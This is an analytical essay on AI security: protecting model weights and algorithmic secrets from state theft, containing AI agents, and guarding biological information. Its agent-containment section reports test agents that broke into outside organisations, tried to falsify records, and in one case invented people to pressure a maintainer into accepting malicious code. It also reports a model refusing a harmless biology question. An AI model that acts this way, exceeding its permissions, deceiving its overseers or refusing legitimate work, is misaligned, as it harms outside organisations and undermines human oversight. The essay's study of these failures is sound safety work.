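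Companies can reduce this drawback, because researchers rarely need their own copy of a model. They can query it over a monitored connection, or visit a secure site if they need to study its internal workings. Both options are slower than unrestricted access, and a company might admit only researchers it expects to be friendly.

Security measures that reduce public scrutiny are harder to excuse. The safety policies that Ben Pace asked Anthropic's staff about would probably be of little use to a thief, but the public needs them to judge whether the company is careful.

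### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Much of the cost of secrecy comes from treating everything inside an AI company as equally sensitive. A rough comparison suggests that it isn't:

| Information | Harm if it leaks | Harm if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high, because the thief can run the model | Moderate, if safety researchers can get supervised access |
| Unpublished training methods | High, because rivals can catch up faster | Moderate, because outsiders can't check how developers trained the model |
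| How capable the newest model is | Uncertain, because the news may calm or alarm rivals | High, because rivals may assume the worst |
| Safety policies and test results | Low, if the company removes details that would help an attacker | High, because nobody can tell how careful the company is |

A company can therefore guard its weights closely while publishing its safety policies and letting inspectors check whether it follows them. Governments could do something similar with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. They suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a data centre's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model, whereas a human inspector might learn or leak other secrets. They call the idea speculative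 but increasingly plausible.

Some security technology could make such agreements easier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers could use hardware that would keep custody of a model's weights to make verifiable commitments about who has access to the model and how they deploy it. If rivals could verify those commitments, they might have less need to spy.

Any agreement to slow down also needs security. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes protecting weights and algorithmic secrets among its measures, and recommends verifying that the weights are secure. If a powerful model leaks during a pause, it is very hard to stop people from using it. This weakens Jordan's argument further, because an agreement that limits what everyone may build also limits what the winner can gain.

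Inspectors would still have to know they were looking at the right model. A state could show them a weaker one, or give them access to its best model after secretly making it perform badly. Inspectors would probably need to find out where the state's advanced chips were and what those chips were running, which is much harder than reading a safety policy.

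## Can the strongest states be kept out, and at what cost?

People who argue about whether AI companies should keep states out assume that the companies could. SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale, is meant to do this. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker it has to stop as about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, and use access that their state has built up over decades.

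Nobody promises complete protection against such an attacker. Some people who want SL5 would accept an 80% to 90% chance that the attacker fails to steal the weights within two years. Some of their critics think even that is unachievable.

### How RAND judged what attackers can do

Much of this debate relies on RAND's 2024 report on model weights, and therefore on the 32 people RAND interviewed. Eighteen worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insiders (employees who steal or help thieves).

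RAND listed a method of attack if it could find a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several of them testified to cases that weren't public. The list has 38 methods in nine groups, including exploiting software that nobody has updated, stealing passwords, bribery, blackmail, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180.

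The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The published scores are a rough middle of their opinions, not a true average. A state can also try more than once, and if each operation has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%.

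Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees but within reach of states. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those eight methods.

RAND's design for SL5 has eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Nobody may approach the weights unsupervised, and guards protect executives and other people who handle sensitive material. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, because companies still had to develop some of the parts and would probably need help from the national security community. But SL5 should be achievable in principle, since RAND left out any measure that would need novel research or might prove infeasible.

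Its experts disagreed much more than this conclusion suggests. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker, and others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most.

### A record of failure

Pessimists can point to many governments and companies that had strong reasons to keep a secret and failed. Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management, including security clearance forms, which contain details a blackmailer could use, such as debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts.

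The CIA kept its staff in a different database, but Ladish explains that this backfired. CIA officers often pose as State Department diplomats, so a diplomat missing from the stolen files looked suspicious. The United States had to withdraw agents from around the world.

The thieves who took the F-35 designs got in through some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft, then used that access to reach others. Lapsus$, the group that stole from Nvidia, wasn't a state, and Ladish says it would be only a slight exaggeration to call it a group of teenagers. It took Nvidia's source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees, and also stole source code from Microsoft. A state could certainly have done the same, though these thefts don't show how much more a state could do.

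These are only the cases we know about. Ladish says that most of the targets on leaked National Security Agency lists don't appear in any public account of a hack. RAND's government interviewees also said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Some security professionals conclude that no feasible amount of spending will keep out a determined major state, and that people who need that much protection shouldn't put their secrets on a computer at all. The record partly supports them, since money and motivation often haven't been enough. But we rarely hear about secrets that stayed secret, so we can't tell from the record how often defenders succeed. An AI company can also keep its weights in a few places, whereas the stolen F-35 designs were spread across many companies.

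Stuxnet is perhaps the hardest case for anyone who thinks the strongest states can be kept out. Iran took very serious steps to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and the United States and Israel still sabotaged it. However, the saboteurs only had to get a small program in, while someone stealing model weights has to get a very large file out.

### Ladish's guesses in 2024

Ladish gave his estimates in a February 2024 talk, and they are now mainly of historical interest. His informed guess was that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He said that reaching SL5 might take five years of research and development, a figure he took from an interim version of RAND's report and didn't feel able to judge. He also guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that this estimate was not well calibrated.

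A cost of that size would be hard for one company to bear alone. Suppose two companies each have a budget of 100, and one spends 33 on security while the other spends 5. That leaves the first with 67 for everything else and the second with 95, so the more responsible company has almost 30% less to compete with. Ladish thought that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but very probably not to SL5.

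He therefore wanted governments to get involved. One reason was that a company can't easily tell whether it has reached SL5. Companies normally hire professional hackers to test their defences, but the best state hackers are better than any a company can hire, and states can do illegal things, such as planting spies on the staff or threatening people at a supplier. Governments also have armed guards and can screen staff in ways that employment law doesn't allow companies to.

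Even so, Ladish called this one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. Alignment may require new scientific discoveries, whereas he thought security mostly requires people to apply what they already know to a very complicated system. That makes security more predictable, though it could still be expensive.

### Brundage's case for guarding weights

Brundage half-jokingly uses the name "security doomers" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts most of their evidence. His argument, published in 2025, is that model weights are an unusually good thing to defend. It starts from the two facts that led RAND to concentrate on them, which are that the file is very large and that few people need direct access to it. The rest goes like this:

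1. Customers and most researchers can question a model, and sometimes even train it further, through software that never hands over the weights.
2. The company can therefore limit how much data leaves the data centre, and use equipment at both ends of each cable to let through only certain kinds.
3. Several people have to approve any transfer of the weights, and guards watch everyone who goes near the chips.
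4. Societies already protect a few very valuable things in this way without making them useless.

The limit on outgoing data depends on simple arithmetic. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes up about two terabytes if each one needs two bytes. This is how long a thief would need to send out the whole file:

| Data the thief can send per second | Time to copy two terabytes |
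|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits | 19 days |
| 1 megabit | 6 months |
| 100 kilobits | 5 years |

At the lowest speed, the model would be obsolete before the thief had finished.

Limiting how much data can leave is difficult because a popular model has to send a lot of it to customers. If the model writes 100 billion tokens a day at four bytes each, it sends out 400 gigabytes a day, which would add up to the size of the weights in five days. A thief who could disguise stolen data as 1% of the model's answers would need about 500 days to steal the weights. The company therefore has to check what is in the traffic as well as limit the total. RAND's experts had a heated debate about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and do little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

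Brundage's two main precedents are nuclear weapons and the private keys at the root of internet cryptography. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York or San Francisco, although plenty of people would like to. Planners also have to be sure the weapons will work when needed, so security and usability can go together. But governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years on this, and a warhead is in storage nearly all the time.

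The root keys are a better comparison in one way, because billions of people rely on them to send emails and buy things online, and a thief could make billions of dollars by misusing one. The keys are tiny, but they can be protected because very few people need direct access and the owners can keep them in specialised hardware. RAND recommends developing similar hardware for AI models, and the experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-proof module for weights as the eighth most important project in the field. This hardware would be much harder to engineer, because a leading model has to run on a great many chips at once.

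Brundage wants to make stealing a model cost much more than building one, which doesn't require perfect protection. He notes that Stuxnet reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and that training runs will soon cost more than that, if they don't already. But RAND points out that a state can reuse the tools, spies and infrastructure it has already paid for, so its next operation may cost much less than the first.

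### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Limits on data transfers don't protect algorithmic secrets. Brundage would guard some of these secrets for a while, but he wouldn't make protecting them the focus of a large joint effort.

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic secrets explains why they are worth stealing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who learned two years of new methods could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power.

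RAND lists 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets and agrees that they are harder to protect than weights, but it calls the problem "not intractable". Its main recommendation is to divide up the information so that few people know all of anything important. The first two of its five security levels are ordinary good practice, and leading developers may already have reached them. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations, move them into shielded rooms, and vet them to government standards. RAND expects these measures to interfere with daily work more than protecting weights would.

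The two positions differ less than they seem to. RAND doesn't claim that every secret needs this much protection, and accepts that a company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods. But if the company protects only its weights, a well-equipped state can still learn how to build the next model.

### What imperfect protection buys

A company that can't stop the strongest states may still stop nearly everyone else. Suppose 50 groups want to steal a model: 40 criminal or terrorist groups, eight lesser states and two of the strongest states. Each has a 5% chance of success per year if the company's security is too weak to stop that type of attacker, and no chance otherwise. In the last column, each of those two states has a 50% chance instead.

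| The company's security stops | Chance of a theft within a year | Chance if each top state has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 50 groups | 92% | 98% |
| The 40 criminal and terrorist groups | 40% | 83% |
| Everyone except the two top states | 10% | 75% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. If the top states are very good at stealing, extensive security work reduces the overall chance of a theft only from 98% to 75%. That will disappoint anyone who thinks any theft would be a disaster, but people who mainly fear terrorists will care more that the terrorists' chance of success falls from 87% to zero.

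Partial protection also constrains the strongest states. If a company can resist a state's standard operations, the state has to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal from it, and can't use that operation elsewhere. Ladish points out that SL4 might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets. The leading AI companies are probably much nearer the top.

The delay may matter as much as the cost. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, so a general-purpose model that takes two years to steal will usually be worse than a free one by the time the thief has it. Weights would still be worth stealing after two years if somebody could extract military secrets from them.

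### A design for SL5

The most detailed plan for keeping out the strongest states comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies and government specialists. Thiergart and colleagues published the task force's first draft standard in March 2026. They want companies to have the option of adopting SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to, but they don't expect immediate adoption. The draft therefore focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

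Under this design, a company would train its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in even more isolated "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. Only approved code could run there, and physical limits on outgoing data would prevent a thief from sending out the weights even if every other defence failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One speculative solution is for the sites to exchange updates by courier once a day.

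A company can't sell online access to a model that runs on a network cut off from the internet. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of companies close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using a model themselves than from selling it. An isolated network avoids the problem of customer traffic in Brundage's plan, but it does little to protect a model that millions of people use. RAND also thought that companies would need more research before they could serve customers at SL5.

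Several parts of such a defence are still missing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, so they can't protect model weights by themselves. The makers of commercial chips also don't claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a major state.

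SL5 may also come too late. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, at or before the time SL5 might become available. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the present course, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

### Who would pay?

Brundage thinks the main drawback of security is that it slows people down. The direct cost of guards, equipment and staff is probably a smaller problem. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and if the company limits each employee to part of its information, fewer people will spot a mistake. He says no company could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. Some traditional methods would be even worse. For example, leading American AI companies can't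 require everyone to have a government security clearance, because they depend on many foreign researchers.

A company also suffers only part of the harm from a theft. Brundage points out that the public may never find out about the theft. National security then suffers, but the company loses neither money nor reputation. Companies therefore have reason to spend less on security than would be best for everyone else. Sceptics expect them to respond to demands for SL5 by adopting something much weaker and calling it equivalent.

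Sharing the work would help. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a chip is working on it, and for well-documented, open-source software that lets staff use and adapt a model without being able to copy it. Many companies could use both. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step, but in 2025 Brundage reported that it still couldn't handle the largest models.

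In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to develop better hardware, software, facilities and staff vetting. Like the Task Force, he wants to give the United States the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important. Developing this option is cheaper than requiring every company to reach SL5 now, and it makes sense for anyone who is unsure how dangerous future models will be.

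The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* also favoured public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage as the most important project, which suggests that they don't expect technical defences to be enough. However, the projects they rated most cost-effective were more modest: first a public collection of security tools and advice, then specifications for testing AI systems with simulated attacks. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations.

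### What companies claim and what the law requires

Brundage wrote in 2025 that AI companies admitted they couldn't yet keep out sophisticated states. Some were working towards this, and others didn't aspire to it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) ties the company's security to how dangerous its models are. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) claims only that this standard protects weights against attackers who don't work for states. The measures include limits on outgoing data, as in Brundage's plan, and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions.

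Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is different from RAND's similarly named SL3. SL3 covers insiders, and RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk. ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who secretly work for a state, whether willingly or not. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It began applying the standard the same month. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting a promise it had never been able to keep or weakening the standard just before having to meet it.

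Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version relies on published roadmaps with detailed safety goals and on reports that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic also reported that ASL-3 had proved feasible, which is encouraging evidence that companies can keep criminals out but isn't evidence about whether they can keep states out.

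All of this is Anthropic's own account, and a list of security measures doesn't show that they work. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants companies to hire an elite outside team, give it plenty of money and access to the company's code, and let it try to steal the weights. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to have outside experts simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders. Passing such a test would be much better evidence than a policy document, but it wouldn't prove that a company had reached SL5, for the reasons Ladish gave.

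The law is less specific than the companies are. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Neither law specifies a security level or which attackers a company has to withstand.

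## Does security also protect against AI systems themselves?

Chaver counts AI systems that exceed their permissions as attackers, as well as people. Her short case for information security is that if AI gets really powerful, we should be very careful about who has access to it and whether it can take unauthorised actions.

The case widened partly because companies now use models differently. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a long task on its own. To be useful it needs computers, passwords and access to internal services, so its position is a bit like that of a new employee whom nobody has vetted. The argument then goes:

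1. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will stay within its task.
2. The newest models are good enough at hacking to get past many ordinary barriers.
3. So a company has to limit what its agents can reach, watch what they do, and be able to stop them quickly.
4. Security engineers already know a lot about doing this with human employees.

Within ten days of one another in July 2026, two leading AI companies and a government institute all had to work on this, although Chaver had thought it highly unlikely that anyone outside the AI safety community would do so.

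### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

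The sandboxes depended on a shared internal service with flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI had a monitoring system in which AI reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't applied it to these tests. People also missed warnings. One team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand what the messages meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

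OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They didn't check OpenAI's own report or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they flag.

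Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon found one, but they believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

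OpenAI's technical report says the agents obtained credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI then shut down the model most responsible and locked away its weights. It is also adding independent layers of isolation. It now monitors the reasoning of all agents that run on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluations. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible.

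*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first pause on 18 August. This pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also kept many other workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

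OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), AI models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those tests, and the earliest incidents happened in April.

The tests should have had no internet access, and Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that there was none. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open. Neither company had checked it carefully enough or was watching the runs as they happened.

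In the worst incident, Claude took credentials from one company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, it broke into an application belonging to a third organisation. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

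The incidents involved three different models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but decided it wasn't, partly because it took the 2026 date on the computers as evidence that the scene was staged. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern mildly encouraging, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

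Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training has resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

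The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The reassignments started in early April, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*, so they did not begin as a response to the July discoveries. Around then, Anthropic was deciding not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's hacking ability.

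### AISI's 122 test runs

The third case differs from the other two because the testers gave the agents internet access on purpose. AISI wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it also had the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated network attack, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent.

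AISI had a sandbox to protect its own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But AISI had no technical barrier between the agents and the public. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

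The most serious attempt was to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. It has since started building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

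### Were these failures of security or of alignment?

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the Hugging Face attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. In July, Anthropic thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models had some reason to believe everything they saw was part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An open connection doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.7 chose to carry on.

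Either security or alignment work could have prevented most of the damage. Claude couldn't have reached real companies if the connection had been closed, whatever its aims, and a better-aligned Claude would have left them alone even with the connection open. People working on security and alignment also need each other. At OpenAI, one team had seen agents exchanging messages, but the people in charge of security incidents didn't understand what that meant.

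Some measures protect against both thieves and AI agents. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data make it harder for a spy to copy a model and for the model to reach outsiders. Other measures protect against only one of these threats. Vetting employees does nothing to stop an agent, and reading an agent's reasoning won't reveal that somebody has bribed an engineer.

The incidents also give outsiders a more direct reason to care about AI companies' security. These agents harmed outsiders without any theft, through faults as ordinary as an internet connection that should have been closed. The objection that rivals will soon catch up greatly weakens the case for guarding weights, but it barely weakens the case for containing a company's own agents, because Hugging Face is no better off if rivals may have an equally capable model a few months later.

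Even rare failures can matter. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company doing a million similar runs would expect about 43 break-ins. The rate depends heavily on the models and the set-up. AISI saw unauthorised actions in one run in twelve when the internet was open.

All of this is evidence of how harm can happen, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The known damage is the theft of credentials and some private data, and a lot of cleanup. The agents that caused it made little effort to hide from people. The OpenAI agents did try to falsify records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

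OpenAI believes that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which suggests that some remedies are feasible. However, OpenAI had improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the incident is a weak test of the system. It is unknown how well the system would detect a different kind of misbehaviour by a model that conceals its reasoning.

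One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That could be right if later systems are better at avoiding detection.

### Would any barrier hold a superintelligence?

The most fundamental objection is that a truly superintelligent AI could evade any protection we put in place, so we should work only on aligning it. Chaver lists this among her reasons against working in the field.

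The July incidents make the objection easier to believe. OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent but still found flaws that the people responsible for the software had missed. AISI's agent targeted a person as well as a computer. A much more capable system would presumably find more flaws and be more persuasive, and it might need to succeed only once.

Disconnecting an AI system from all networks can contain it, however intelligent it is, but only if nobody uses it. To get any benefit from a model, people have to read its answers, run its code or act on its advice, and each of these gives it some influence over the outside world. A company could check everything that comes out, but checking gets harder as the system becomes more capable than its checkers.

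Chaver replies, more modestly, that security matters most if AI reaches a dangerous level before anyone has solved alignment. There may then be a period when AI systems can do great harm but people can still contain them. Barriers can be useful during that period even if they eventually fail.

How much barriers against AI systems help depends on how long they keep working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncontained systems have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that good barriers cut this to 5%. Over three years, the barriers raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 51% to 86%. Over six months, they raise it from 89% to 97%. In both cases, people still have to solve alignment before the barriers stop working, or agree not to build anything more powerful.

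This seems a good answer to the claim that only alignment counts. It would fail if AI went from harmless to unstoppable almost at once, but the systems of 2026 are already somewhere in between, since they broke into several organisations and people then shut them down. It is less clear whether security can keep up for long. Anthropic says that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, and models' hacking skills are growing quickly.

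Slowing the models down is one way for security to keep up with them. Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training because it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI describes its own measures as costly and says they delayed its research. Companies with close rivals will be reluctant to slow down often.

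Barriers can also encourage people to take risks. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests without the usual safeguards because they trusted the test environments to contain the models. OpenAI later found that its normal instructions and software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. A company that trusts its containment too much might keep using a system it would otherwise have switched off.

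The reply to the superintelligence objection also depends on what people do when a barrier starts to fail. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

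## How much biological risk comes from information that security could protect?

An AI company mainly has to guard one very large file, but dangerous biological information is scattered across journals, laboratory notebooks, company databases and AI models. Many of the people who hold it have never thought of themselves as targets. How much security could achieve in biology depends on how much of this information is still secret, who would try to steal it, and what else they would need to use it.

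### Why an attacker would want defenders' notes

The first reason for security is that an attacker would want defenders' own notes on weak points. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that defenders' ideas might be better than attackers' own, because biosecurity researchers are often better educated or more creative than would-be terrorists, and there are probably many more of them. A group that would never have thought of a particular attack could learn about it from a report on how to prevent it.

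States are the other worry. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser had the impression that many national security specialists believed some states were running biological weapons programmes. Their impression came from private conversations and a few public statements, such as a 2018 press briefing on American biodefence. They also thought that outbreaks started by people, especially by states, accounted for much of the risk of a global biological catastrophe. States are also the best hackers, but Zabel and Muehlhauser give no example of a weapons programme that advanced by stealing research files.

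*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues more generally that as biotechnology advances, the main security concern is moving from biological materials to biological information. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to discover, because it saves the attacker the most work. That piece might be practical know-how that no paper describes.

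Lewis and colleagues also point out that the danger of publishing a discovery depends on who the attackers are. If the only attackers are a few highly sophisticated ones, they probably know anything that is easy to discover or will soon work it out, so publishing it does little harm and may help defenders. Publishing even an easy discovery is risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers, because a lot of them would never have made it themselves.

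This complicates the argument about state hackers. Suppose a state's scientists could work out a secret in one year, and a small terrorist group would need thirty. Stealing it would save the terrorists far more time, but the state is much more likely to succeed. So defences against hackers are most valuable when a secret would be hard even for a state's scientists to discover, or when terrorists become good at hacking, which AI has made more likely since 2019.

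### Four places where the information is

| Where the information is | Examples | What security can do |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Papers, and genetic sequences on public websites | Almost nothing, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Held by researchers | Unpublished results, and notes on weak points in defences | A lot, if few people have copies and nobody plans to publish |
| Held by firms and laboratories | Private databases, customer records, and the lists that DNA makers check orders against | A lot, against both theft and tampering |
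| Held inside AI models | What a chatbot knows about biology, and what a model trained on DNA can design | Something, but only for models whose weights aren't public |

Published information can become more dangerous over time. Crawford and colleagues give the example of a deadly human virus whose genome scientists put online before anyone could synthesize DNA cheaply. Publishing it wasn't particularly dangerous then, but someone with enough skill might now be able to build the virus from the genome. Information security can't reduce this risk because the genome is already public.

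Researchers' private notes are much easier to protect. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that security specialists could work out who might attack a small research group, choose suitable defences, and advise on which research to pursue given how well the group can protect the results. Sometimes it is safest not to create the information. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a flaw in the software that checks DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards a real hazard. Laboratory work to prove that the flaw matters could spread dangerous knowledge, so the people who find it should probably leave that work to professionals who work under classification rules.

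According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), private holders of biological data are responsible for securing it. A drug company has good commercial reasons to protect a promising compound, but less reason to protect data that would be useful to a terrorist and worthless to a competitor.

Protecting the information in AI models takes more than securing their weights. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users who want access to advanced capabilities. Someone who stole the weights could bypass this vetting, so securing closed models reduces biological risk. But people can also ask an open-weight model that is a few months behind the closed ones.

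bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test of the difference. A molecular biologist wrote a question about how an ordinary laboratory technique works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and the biologist gave the best two answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One of those two answers cost five cents. This was a single harmless question, graded by the person who wrote it, so it says little about how the models would handle a dangerous one. It does show that a safeguard can get in the way of a legitimate scientist who has other models to turn to.

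### Restricting data before anyone publishes it

Since nobody can recall published data, some researchers want to control the most dangerous data from the moment scientists create it. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea after a conference in 2025. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from the data:

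| Level | What a model could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of who used the data |
| 2 | How animal viruses with pandemic potential behave, including whether they could jump to people | Proof of identity |
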